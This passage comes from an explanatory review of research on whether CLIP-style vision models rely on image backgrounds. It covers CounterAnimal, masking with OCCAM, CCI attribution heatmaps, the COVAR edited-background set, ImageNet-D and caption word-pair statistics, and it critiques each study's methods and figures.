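| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 30.2 (reference) | 19.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's pairs | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's pairs | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |

When the groups were chosen using an ImageNet model, the contrast reversed. The gaps for all the ImageNet models grew by 5 to 12 points and became larger than those for comparable CLIP-style models.

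Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that their method works. They argue that web captions and ImageNet contain different misleading correlations, so each kind of model has its own weaknesses and needs its own test. They may be right, but we would also expect the reversal if models of the same kind tend to find the same photographs difficult, for whatever reason. Either way, the original contrast does not show that ImageNet models depend less on backgrounds in general. Averaging the two versions gives a rough idea of the gaps a neutral selection might produce. The average gap is 14.2 points for the ImageNet ViT-B/16, 16.8 for OpenAI's and 14.5 for the one trained on DFN-2B.

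The same appendix strengthens the case that CLIP-style models have a problem of their own. No CLIP model was used to choose the groups in CounterAnimal-I, yet every CLIP-style model lost 9 to 21 points of accuracy on the hard group. Most of the larger ones lost about as much as they had on CounterAnimal. But the two versions overlap. Of nine animals whose backgrounds Wang and colleagues compared, eight had the same easy background in both versions, while the hard background usually differed.

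### Chat models on the same photographs

Wang and colleagues also tested two early multimodal chat models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA 1.5. To save computing time, they gave each model 20 possible names per animal instead of 1,000, using the names that were most confusing for the reference CLIP model. They asked "What is the main object in the image?" and took the name with the highest probability as the model's answer.

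The paper's main table for this comparison mistakenly repeats CLIP's scores for choosing among 1,000 names, although the chat models chose among only 20. An appendix gives the correct scores.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap | Share of easy accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 8.3 | 17% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 40.1% | 30.1% | 10.0 | 25% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | 72.1% | 14.3 | 17% |
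| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 90.1% | 80.5% | 9.7 | 11% |

The mistake makes little difference, since the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 changes only from 15.1 to 14.3 points. The chat models' smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because these models got most of the easy photographs wrong and so had less accuracy to lose. As a share of accuracy on the easy photographs, LLaVA lost more than either CLIP model, and MiniGPT-4 lost about as much as OpenAI's CLIP model.

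The two systems' low scores partly reflect how Wang and colleagues asked the question. Accuracy fell further when they asked for a detailed description. It fell severely when they asked about each name in turn ("Is there a … in the image?"), because the models often answered yes for animals that weren't there. Both systems process images with a CLIP-style encoder, so they are not an independent alternative to CLIP. The comparison is weak evidence that adding a language model removes the background problem.

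### Masking the background

Later work has kept the original interpretation of *CounterAnimal*. *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates ways of steering image embeddings, describes the drop as evidence that CLIP partly relies on the background. Rubinstein and colleagues tested that interpretation, reasoning that if the background causes the drop, the drop should disappear when the image shows only the animal.

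Their method, OCCAM, starts with a segmentation model called HQES, which divides a picture into objects and regions. OCCAM discards regions that are tiny, badly fragmented or spread around the picture's edges. For each remaining region, it paints the rest of the picture grey, crops the picture to a square around the region, and enlarges the crop to CLIP's input size.

To select the region that is the animal, the main experiments use the one for which CLIP gives the highest probability to the correct label. This wouldn't work in a real application, where the label is unknown. Rubinstein and colleagues present it as a measure of how well CLIP could do if the object were already known. They also tried a method that needs no label, which selects the region where the predictions of five CLIP models were least uncertain.

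The table shows results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. ImageNet-9 is the nine-class set by Xiao and colleagues, used here with random backgrounds. ImageNet-D contains computer-generated pictures of objects in unexpected settings.

| Test | Whole picture | Mask chosen without label | Mask chosen with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
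| ImageNet-9, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, accuracy | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| CounterAnimal, easy–hard gap | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points |

Masking out the background nearly solved Waterbirds and UrbanCars, but more than half of CounterAnimal's gap remained. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that CounterAnimal's hard photographs are harder, by perhaps 8 to 10 points, for reasons other than the background.

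Using the correct label to choose a mask could have distorted this result, because the method might pick a patch of snow that makes "polar bear" more likely. When Rubinstein and colleagues checked a sample of 100 Waterbirds pictures, the method had chosen something other than the bird in only five. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was also close to the 96.7% they got with exact outlines of the birds. On CounterAnimal, the gap was almost the same when they chose masks without the label. The label therefore doesn't seem to explain why the gap shrank, or why so much of it remained.

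Choosing the right region is still a practical problem. When the region was chosen without the label, masking lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, choosing the region where a single CLIP model was most confident gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.6%, lower than without masking.

The crop is a more serious complication because it also enlarges the animal. If animals in the hard photographs tend to be smaller, enlarging them would narrow the gap even if the background had no effect. The first round of filtering limits this problem by removing photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the picture, but size can still vary a good deal. Cropping the photographs without painting the background grey would show how much of the 6.5-point reduction comes from size.

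Imperfect masks could have the opposite effect. A segmentation model may not cleanly separate a brown bird from brown grass, leaving some grass in the picture or removing part of the bird. When Rubinstein and colleagues used a weaker segmentation method, FT-Dinosaur, the gap fell only to 12.7 points, compared with 8.5 for HQES. Better masks than those from HQES might reduce it further.

They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the mask as an extra channel alongside red, green and blue. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, or to 16.4 without the label. This small drop is weak evidence against the background explanation, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and the mask only indicates where to concentrate. For the same reason, the 15.2-point gap is a poor measure of how hard the animals are on their own. On Waterbirds, the same approach raised worst-group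 accuracy from 79.8% to 89.1%, compared with 96.0% when the background was painted grey. Rubinstein and colleagues took this as a sign that backgrounds still affected AlphaCLIP.

Still, some animals in the hard group probably look different from those in the easy group, and masking cannot remove those differences. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and brown in summer, so photographs of them on grass mostly show their brown summer coat or plumage. The reference model's accuracy on arctic foxes fell from 67.5% on snow to 26.1% on grass, but those figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the grass and how much to the brown fur. Vultures also look different in the sky, where their wings are spread, than in a tree, where they are folded.

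The share of the gap that masking removes also varies by model. With or without the background, the gap stayed at about 10 points for ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. These models may have little background shortcut left to detect. If so, ranking models by their easy–hard gaps could understate how much the better ones have improved, because part of each gap comes from the photographs themselves.

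### Tracing each error to part of the picture

Accuracy alone cannot show which part of a picture led to an answer. A model may correctly name a water ouzel, a small bird that lives beside streams, because of the water around it, or base its answer on a jaguar's body and still call it a cheetah. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) gives both examples as objections to CounterAnimal. It also suggests that the errors on flamingos may come from the birds' different poses in the two groups.

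They developed a method called Concept Cluster Importance (CCI) to trace individual answers. ViT-B/16 divides a picture into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. It computes an embedding for each patch and a summary that becomes the embedding of the whole picture. Attention determines how much information each of these takes from the others. CCI works as follows.

1. It sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar embeddings. One cluster might cover a bird's body and another the water.
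2. It blocks attention to one cluster, by setting the scores that direct attention to those patches to minus infinity. The patches then contribute nothing to the summary.
3. It measures how far the similarity between the picture and a class prompt falls.
4. It repeats this for every cluster and turns the falls into shares of the total.

If s is the original similarity and s with subscript k is the similarity with cluster k blocked, the importance of that cluster is

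$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Suppose there are only two clusters and the original similarity is 0.28. If blocking the bird lowers it to 0.20 and blocking the water lowers it to 0.26, the drops are 0.08 and 0.02, so the bird gets 80% of the importance and the water 20%. Colouring the patches by importance produces a heatmap.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether these heatmaps identify the parts of a picture that affect CLIP's predictions. When they replaced the heatmaps' highest-ranked pixels with noise, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell faster than with heatmaps from any other method they tried.

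For each wrong answer on CounterAnimal, researchers made a heatmap for the class that CLIP had chosen. They used another model, GroundedSAM, to separate the foreground from the background, then classified the error as foreground-driven or background-driven by comparing the heatmap's overlap with each. For foreground-driven errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the correct and chosen categories look alike, and if so, counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

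CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The figures for background-driven errors were 6.23% and 7.26%. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their similarity undermines the assumption that the accuracy gap is mainly due to the background. They classified 60.4% of the errors as fine-grained confusions.

The paper does not specify what these are percentages of, but they must be shares of the errors. CLIP misclassified fewer than half of the photographs, so fine-grained confusions could not make up 60.4% of all photographs. On a later poster about the work, Agarwal and colleagues also describe background-driven errors as a small fraction of prediction failures.

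This changes the comparison somewhat. Converting the figures to shares of all photographs gives

$$0.321 \times 6.23\% \approx 2.0\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.466 \times 7.26\% \approx 3.4\%$$

Background-driven errors were therefore about 70% more frequent in the hard group, but they accounted for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, or about a tenth. OCCAM's masks removed about two fifths of the gap for a different model, ViT-L/14. The results differ partly because masking tests whether the answers change when the background is removed, whereas CCI identifies which part of the picture contributes most to the chosen label's score.

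### When the background decides between similar animals

A background can determine which label a model chooses even when it contributes little to that label's score. In the invented example below, CLIP is given a photo of a jaguar in long grass and chooses between two prompts.

| What CLIP can see | Similarity to "jaguar" | Similarity to "cheetah" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.270 | 0.275 | Cheetah |
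| Animal blocked | 0.190 | 0.195 | Cheetah |
| Grass blocked | 0.268 | 0.265 | Jaguar |

The grass causes the mistake, because CLIP answers correctly without it. But blocking the animal lowers the similarity to "cheetah" by 0.080, while blocking the grass lowers it by only 0.010. The heatmap assigns 89% of the importance to the animal, so CCI would classify the error as foreground-driven. GPT-4o would probably also label it a fine-grained confusion, because jaguars and cheetahs look alike.

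The animal adds a lot to both labels' scores, and those contributions cancel out when CLIP compares the two. A better test would measure how blocking each cluster changes the gap between the chosen label's score and the correct label's. The example is plausible, since Sahoo and colleagues found shifts in the gap between the top two scores.

It also means that the same error can be both "fine-grained" and "background-driven". Slight background evidence is most likely to change the answer when two animals look alike. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that many CounterAnimal errors are close calls of this kind. When they accepted the right name anywhere in the top five answers, the gap for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 15.1 to 2.9 points.

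CCI could also underestimate the background's influence. According to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, GroundedSAM's foreground masks are meant to include other prominent objects, such as a bucket beside an animal. In CounterAnimal, "human" is the hard background for dung beetles, cicadas and whiptail lizards. If CLIP misidentifies a beetle because of the hand holding it, CCI may count the hand as foreground.

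The supplement also differs from the paper on where CCI blocks attention, describing it as only in the last layer of the image encoder rather than in every layer. By the last layer, the patches that cover the animal have already taken in information from their surroundings, so blocking the background only there would leave some of its influence in place.

In the supplement's results for Waterbirds, where the background is known to matter, CCI gave the background an average importance of only about 0.16 among the pictures that CLIP misclassified. Agarwal and colleagues cite this as a success because a rival method gave 0.04. Some of CLIP's errors will have had other causes, but the 0.16 figure suggests that a low score for the background on CounterAnimal does not rule out a substantial effect.

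Another way to test the explanation is to compare similar-looking animals whose easy and hard backgrounds are reversed. CounterAnimal includes two similar ground birds, the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and the easy background for each, snow or grass, is the hard one for the other. The same is true of garter snakes and hognose snakes, with grass and earth. If photographs on snow were simply harder to classify, models should do worse on all birds photographed there. The scores below are for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was not used to choose the easy and hard groups.

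| Animal | Accuracy on first background | Accuracy on second background |
|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan | 89.5% (snow) | 53.3% (grass) |
| Prairie chicken | 32.2% (snow) | 60.6% (grass) |
| Garter snake | 31.3% (earth) | 75.6% (grass) |
| Hognose snake | 38.9% (earth) | 16.3% (grass) |

In both pairs, the background that makes one animal easier to recognise makes the other harder, so one background being harder overall can't explain the results. The pattern isn't universal, however. King snakes were easier for the reference model to recognise on earth than on grass, but OpenAI's model recognised about 18% of them on either background.

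Zaazou and Thomas built a harsher test from pairs of animals such as the ptarmigan and prairie chicken. They trained a classifier on photographs where each animal appeared on only one background, then tested it mostly on photographs with the backgrounds swapped. The training data therefore definitely contained a correlation between animal and background, but the test measures what a classifier learns from those photographs, not what CLIP had already learned from the web.

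For zero-shot CLIP, the prairie chicken is more informative than the ptarmigan, because the ptarmigan's summer plumage could explain much of its drop on grass. Prairie chickens stay brown all year, and OpenAI's model was still only about half as likely to recognise them on snow. Pose, distance or light could account for part of that difference, since the photographs show different birds.

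## Tests that replace the background by editing

Researchers can use image-editing software to keep the animal from one photograph and place it in any number of new scenes. If the edit works, the species, pose and coat stay the same and only the surroundings change.

*Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey of these tools, describes three steps that recent systems typically follow. One model interprets the user's instruction, another outlines the object to separate it from the background, and a third fills the background with new scenery, which is called inpainting. Because inpainting generates the scene around the object, the join can look more natural than in cut-and-paste pictures such as those in Waterbirds.

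### The same objects in 20 scenes

Agarwal and colleagues built the COVAR ("controlled variants") dataset because they thought CounterAnimal's two backgrounds per animal were too few. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, such as African elephants, slugs, submarines and cauliflowers. An editing model called Emu2 then produced 33,000 pictures by placing the object from each photograph in 20 scenes, including a railway track, a desert, a living room, the open ocean and a city at night.

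They then made 11 more versions of each picture: four with a smaller object, two from a new viewpoint, one flipped left to right, one upside down, one rotated, one shifted and one cropped. The full collection has 396,000 pictures.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet names, scored 52.2% on the pictures with new backgrounds. Averaged across the 33 classes, this was 23.78 points below its accuracy on the original photographs. The drop varied widely by class, from little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points each for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

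ImageNet includes several other lizards, and it has snails as well as slugs, so a slight influence from the background may be enough to change the answer, as with the jaguar in long grass. Few other classes look like a warplane, so an unusual setting is less likely to change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that classes with small losses with ViT-B/16 usually had small losses with other models too. Barn spiders were one exception, with a relative loss of about 20% with ViT-B/16 and 80% with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

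### What else could lower the scores

Some of the 23.78 points may have been lost because the editor damaged the object, not because of a background shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues prompted Emu2 to "edit only the background and keep the foreground subject intact", and relied on it to follow the instruction. The classes that lost most were slugs and small lizards, which have fine markings that an editor could easily blur.

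Editing tools can also add unrequested objects. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026), a paper on object detection, describes an attempt to use two other tools, GLIDE and Inpaint Anything, to replace backgrounds. The tools left the edges of objects blurry and tended to add extra objects to the scene. If Emu2 drew a train on the railway track, a model that answered "bullet train" would be describing something in the picture.

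Even a perfect edit removes useful evidence. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) used a detector to crop pictures to the main object before giving them to SigLIP 2. Cropping lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 4.97 points, from 82.12% to 77.15%. Some of that loss came from crops around the wrong object, but none came from misleading backgrounds, since the crops left hardly any background. On CounterAnimal's hard photographs, cropping raised accuracy by only 0.60 points.

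The drop on COVAR therefore combines the loss of a helpful scene, the effect of a misleading one, and any damage from editing. A fairer comparison would use only edited pictures, such as a camel placed in a desert and the same camel placed in a living room. Because Emu2 generated both scenes, much of the damage from editing should cancel out.

Agarwal and colleagues listed the labels that ViT-B/16 chose most often for each scene. The lists were very different, even though every scene contains the same objects in the same numbers. A model that ignored backgrounds would have produced nearly identical lists.

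| Scene | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Railway track | locomotive, bullet train, freight car |
| Rocky shore | water ouzel, hermit crab |
| Tropical forest | chimpanzee, bulbul |
| Sky | vulture, airship |
| Swamp | bullfrog |
| Desert | Arabian camel |

Many of these answers could be correct, since COVAR includes camels and bullfrogs, and a model may recognise them best in their usual habitats. But "bullet train" and "freight car" are not among the 33 classes, so those answers were always wrong unless Emu2 had added a train. They are the clearest sign in COVAR that a model can base its answer on the scene.

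### Shrinking the object

Agarwal and colleagues also used CCI, their method for tracing an answer to parts of the picture, to estimate the share of errors that were background-driven. For ViT-B/16, this share rose from 6.7% on CounterAnimal to 15.6% on COVAR's new backgrounds. The table shows results for the same model under the other changes. The last column is the share multiplied by the error rate, which gives the number of background-driven errors per 100 pictures.

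| Change | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| Flipped left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 6.6 |
| Shifted | 51.7% | 14.0% | 6.8 |
| Cropped | 54.8% | 13.1% | 5.9 |
| Upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2 |
| Rotated | 42.6% | 16.0% | 9.2 |
| New viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4 |
| Smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4 |

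Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy about as much as shrinking the object did, but only shrinking the object greatly raised the background's share. In one example, CLIP recognised an elephant at normal size but called it a freight car when it was small and near a railway track. Every class lost at least about 25 points when the object shrank, including zebras, which lost only about 5 on average from the other changes.

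It is debatable whether relying on the background counts as a shortcut here. Agarwal and colleagues shrank objects by using software to paint more scenery around the picture, up to eight times the original size. If that means eight times the width, the whole original photograph is 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, and the object covers at most about three of ViT-B/16's patches. With so few pixels showing the animal, using the scene to identify it is reasonable.

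The measurement may also exaggerate the rise, because almost any heatmap will overlap a background that fills nearly the whole picture. A tiny object may even fall in the same cluster of patches as the ground beneath it.

### Eighteen models compared

The next table gives the results for all 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Input widths are in pixels. The bigG model size is larger than H, and SO is a design with about 400 million parameters.

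| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Per 100 pictures | Share of errors, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3 | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5 | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4 | 30.1% |
| ViT-L/14 (336) | OpenAI | 57.6% | 15.3% | 6.5 | 28.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8 | 35.5% |
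| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5 | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8 | 32.7% |
| ViT-B/32 (256) | DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4 | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3 | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9 | 30.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1% | 15.7% | 6.4 | 29.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 63.2% | 16.2% | 6.0 | 29.4% |
| ViT-H/14 (378) | DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5 | 30.4% |
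| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (256) | WebLI | 57.5% | 16.5% | 7.0 | 33.6% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 (256) | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3 | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (384) | WebLI | 64.1% | 19.8% | 7.1 | 36.8% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 (512) | WebLI | 64.9% | 20.3% | 7.1 | 39.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3 | 42.3% |

Larger models made about as many background-driven errors as smaller ones, and were more accurate mostly because they made fewer errors of other kinds. OpenAI's three models with 224-pixel inputs made 7.3, 7.5 and 7.4 background-driven errors per 100 pictures, and the three LAION models made between 6.5 and 6.8.

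Agarwal and colleagues concluded that models trained on curated data, such as DataComp-1B, depend less on backgrounds, but their results support this only weakly. The best comparison is among the four ViT-L/14 models with 224-pixel inputs, which differ mainly in training data. The background's share of their errors was 15.7% for both DataComp-1B and DFN-2B, 16.9% for LAION-2B and 17.1% for OpenAI's data. These shares span only 1.4 points, and the test was derived from only 1,650 photographs. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel inputs had a share of 15.3%, lower than either curated model, so higher input resolution made as much difference as the choice of data.

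At ViT-B/32 the order was reversed, with a share of 23.6% for DataComp's model and 14.0% for OpenAI's. The paper also gives ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B as an example of a large model that still makes many background-driven errors when the object is small. But DFN-5B is a filtered dataset, and that model's share was about the same as DataComp's ViT-L/14's.

The evidence for curation is stronger when the object is small. In that case, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B had a share of 35.5%, compared with about 30% for the other three models. This suggests that loosely filtered data may do some harm, but it doesn't show a difference between the modern filtered sets and OpenAI's 2021 collection.

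Background-driven errors made up a higher share of all errors in the SigLIP 2 models, from 19.8% to 36.0%. Training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original SigLIP was also trained on WebLI and its share was only 16.5%. The two ViT-B/16 versions of SigLIP 2 had higher shares partly because they made fewer errors of other kinds. They made 7.1 background-driven errors per 100 pictures, and the original SigLIP made 7.0. The other two SigLIP 2 models made more background-driven errors than the original.

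### Patch size and an older test with noise

Smaller patches reduced reliance on the background in DataComp's models but mostly not in OpenAI's, although Agarwal and colleagues wrote that they do so "consistently". Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches cut the share of background-driven errors from 23.6% to 14.2% for DataComp's models. For OpenAI's, the share rose slightly, from 14.0% to 15.6%, and it was also higher with the smaller patches in six of the seven other versions of the pictures. The exception was the version with a smaller object, where smaller patches have an advantage because a shrunken animal can fit inside a single 32-pixel patch.

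An earlier test, in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), found only a slight benefit for OpenAI's models. It left the scene in place and added random noise to parts of it. Paid workers judged which visual features of each ImageNet class belonged to the object and which only tended to appear with it, and their judgments were used to produce masks for all 1,000 classes. Core accuracy is the model's accuracy with noise everywhere except on the object, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise on the object. If noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model must have been using that region.

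Some models tolerate noise better than others, wherever it falls. To allow for this, Singla and colleagues divided the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for a model with the same average:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{a_C + a_S}{2}$$

Here a_C and a_S are core and spurious accuracy, and RCS is "relative core sensitivity". A higher RCS is supposed to indicate more reliance on the object.

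| Model | No noise | Noise around object | Noise on object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 58.9% | 0.14 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 73.1% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 0.12 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 55.9% | 31.2% | 0.28 |
| ConViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 94.8% | 93.8% | 91.1% | 0.18 |

The two CLIP vision transformers had the lowest RCS of all 42 models in the study, and Singla and colleagues called them "highly susceptible" to misleading features. The size of the accuracy drops suggests a milder problem. CLIP's ViT-B/16 lost 17.7 points when noise was added to the object, more than twice the 7.3 points it lost when noise was added around the object.

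RCS also ranks some models oddly. CLIP's ResNet-50 lost 12.9 points when the surroundings were noisy, more than ViT-B/16 did, yet its RCS was twice as high. ConViT, an ImageNet-trained transformer, lost only 1.0 point from noisy surroundings but still scored lower than the ResNet. Its score is low because it can recognise an object through noise. The noise was moderate and left much of the object visible, so high accuracy with a noisy object doesn't mean that the model relied on the surroundings. Replacing the scene is a better test, because the new scene suggests a specific wrong answer.

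### Pictures generated from scratch

A text-to-image generator can put an object into a scene without starting from a photograph. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) prompted Stable Diffusion with phrases such as "A backpack in the wheat field", combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds. They also varied texture and material, but most images in the final set vary the background.

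CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 95.79% of ImageNet-D's background images correctly, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet. This counts against the idea that strange scenes or generated images are difficult for CLIP in general. The same type of model scored 56.5% on COVAR, and the objects may explain much of the difference. ImageNet-D consists of things like backpacks, benches and ladles, with none of COVAR's lizards and slugs, and an image generator asked for a backpack will probably draw a very typical one.

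The test set that Zhang and colleagues published contains only pictures that four models, three of them CLIP models, all got wrong. People then removed any picture in which the object was missing or unrecognisable, which left 3,764 background pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16, which was not used to select them, scored 20.64% on these pictures.

Selection alone can produce a score that low. When Zhang and colleagues selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, ViT-B/16 scored 11.09%, below its 21.9% on ImageNet-D as a whole. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often backgrounds mislead CLIP. If anything, CLIP did relatively well, since an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored only 10.49% on the background pictures, even though most of the models used to select them were CLIP models.

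The set is more useful for studying the rare failures. CLIP labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. Rubinstein and colleagues masked the backgrounds with grey, which more than tripled ViT-L/14's accuracy and confirms that the scene matters here. SigLIP reached 78.5% accuracy with masks chosen using the label.

ViT-L/14 scored 17.6% without masking, but it should have scored zero because it was one of the four models used for selection. Rubinstein and colleagues must have used different prompts, category names or image preparation. That was enough to correct about one answer in six, so many of these failures were evidently narrow.

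### People moved into the wrong scene

Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) applied the same approach to actions in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*. They used videos that show a person doing one action against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Because CLIP takes single images, they used it to classify the middle frame of each video as one of 400 actions.

CLIP ViT-B/32 named the person's action in 4.32% of the videos and the background's action in 15.07%. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 4.06% and 20.01%. Both models named the background's action several times as often as the person's, but more than three quarters of their answers matched neither. The pattern was easier to see when the models had only five options, which included both actions.

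| Model | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 29.25% | 53.66% |
| SigLIP 2 | 25.46% | 58.91% |
| Slow-Only (trained on action videos) | 35.81% | 55.41% |
| InternVL3-78B (chat model) | 45.73% | 48.39% |

The background affected CLIP's predictions most when it was distinctive. CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time when the background came from a weather forecast. When the background came from a video of clarinet playing, which can happen almost anywhere, CLIP never predicted that action.

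These results are more extreme than those for objects, partly because the task is harder. A person's pose in a single frame often gives little information about what they are doing. CLIP got only 5.75% right on a separate set of mimed actions, which had no matching scene to help or mislead it. A weather map is stronger evidence than a pose, so relying on it is more reasonable than labeling a clearly visible elephant a freight car.

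Zhou and colleagues tested this idea with InternVL3, which can take several frames at once. With more frames, it named the person's action more often and the background's less often. Larger versions of InternVL3 were also better at naming the person's action, but they chose the background's action about as often as the smaller ones did.

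## Linking errors to words that share captions

If CLIP-style models learn shortcuts from web captions, they should make more mistakes on pictures of things that those captions rarely mention together. Qu and Xie tested this by counting the words in the LAION-400M captions and comparing the counts with a model's errors. The model was less accurate on pictures of things whose names seldom shared a caption, although some of the difference may come from how Qu and Xie made the pictures.

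### Counting pairs of words

Counting shared captions isn't enough, because two very common words share many captions even if they have nothing to do with each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) allows for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both. Suppose that out of a million captions, 2,000 contain "teapot", 1,000 contain "saucer" and 200 contain both. If the words were unrelated, we would expect 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.001 = 2 captions to contain both. The pair is 100 times as common as expected by chance, so its PMI is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. PMI is zero when two words share captions as often as expected by chance, and negative when they do so less often.

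PMI comes from the study of language. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), Church and Hanks found in 1990 that words with high PMI are usually related in meaning, such as "drink" and "coffee". Using PMI to study pictures assumes that captions mention what the pictures show. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they did not check this against pictures labelled by people. Captions probably leave out many backgrounds, since someone posting a photograph of a polar bear has little reason to mention the snow.

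Qu and Xie removed filler words from the captions and kept the 21,718 remaining words that appeared more than 10,000 times. These words can form about 236 million pairs. The PMI values they published are all negative because they divided their counts by the number of words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding about 19 puts the values roughly on the usual scale.

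### Pictures of unlikely pairs

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, called GenPairs, to cover the whole range of PMI, including pairs that never share a caption.

1. They paired an ImageNet class with another noun or adjective, the "accessory". A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, weeded out accessories that are hard to picture, such as "success".
2. Llama wrote a one-sentence caption for each pair, with instructions to make both words the focus of the picture.
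3. An image generator, Flux.1-dev, drew a picture from each caption.
4. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M tried to name the ImageNet class.

Accuracy rose steadily with the pair's PMI (r = 0.97), and the model was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. When Qu and Xie averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each caption, the correlation rose to 0.99 and the difference to 18 points.

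The table gives four of their examples, with PMI converted approximately to the usual scale.

| Accessory | ImageNet class | PMI | Compared with chance | CLIP's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Banana | 1.2 | 3 times as common | Banana |
| Cable | Music speaker | 0.0 | As common | Music speaker |
| Corral | Chambered nautilus | −1.8 | One sixth as common | Night snake |
| Butter | Music speaker | −4.7 | One hundredth as common | Joystick |

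These mistakes differ from calling an elephant on a railway track a freight car, because neither a corral nor butter suggests the answer CLIP gave. The model may have lacked the usual supporting evidence, or the object itself may have looked odd.

The captions for the two speakers point to the second possibility. Llama described the speaker with the cable as having a "sleek design", seen in close-up, and the one with the butter as a vintage speaker in a carved wooden case, in a "surreal and whimsical scene". The odd pairing led to an odd-looking speaker, which might have been harder to recognise even without the butter. Flux also learned from existing pictures, so it may draw rare combinations less well. Qu and Xie list this as a limitation, though they judged its pictures realistic even for low-PMI pairs.

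Larger models did only slightly better. Qu and Xie tested four models trained on LAION-400M, and the difference between high and low PMI fell from 14.8 points for the smallest, ViT-B/32, to 13.4 for the largest, EVA01-g/14. They did not test larger datasets. They argue that collecting enough examples of every combination would be impractical, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects.

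### A high correlation from a modest effect

The correlation of 0.97 makes the effect sound stronger than it is. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a 14-point difference in accuracy could not produce such a high correlation across individual pictures. Qu and Xie must have averaged accuracy over groups of pictures with similar PMI, although their paper does not describe the groups.

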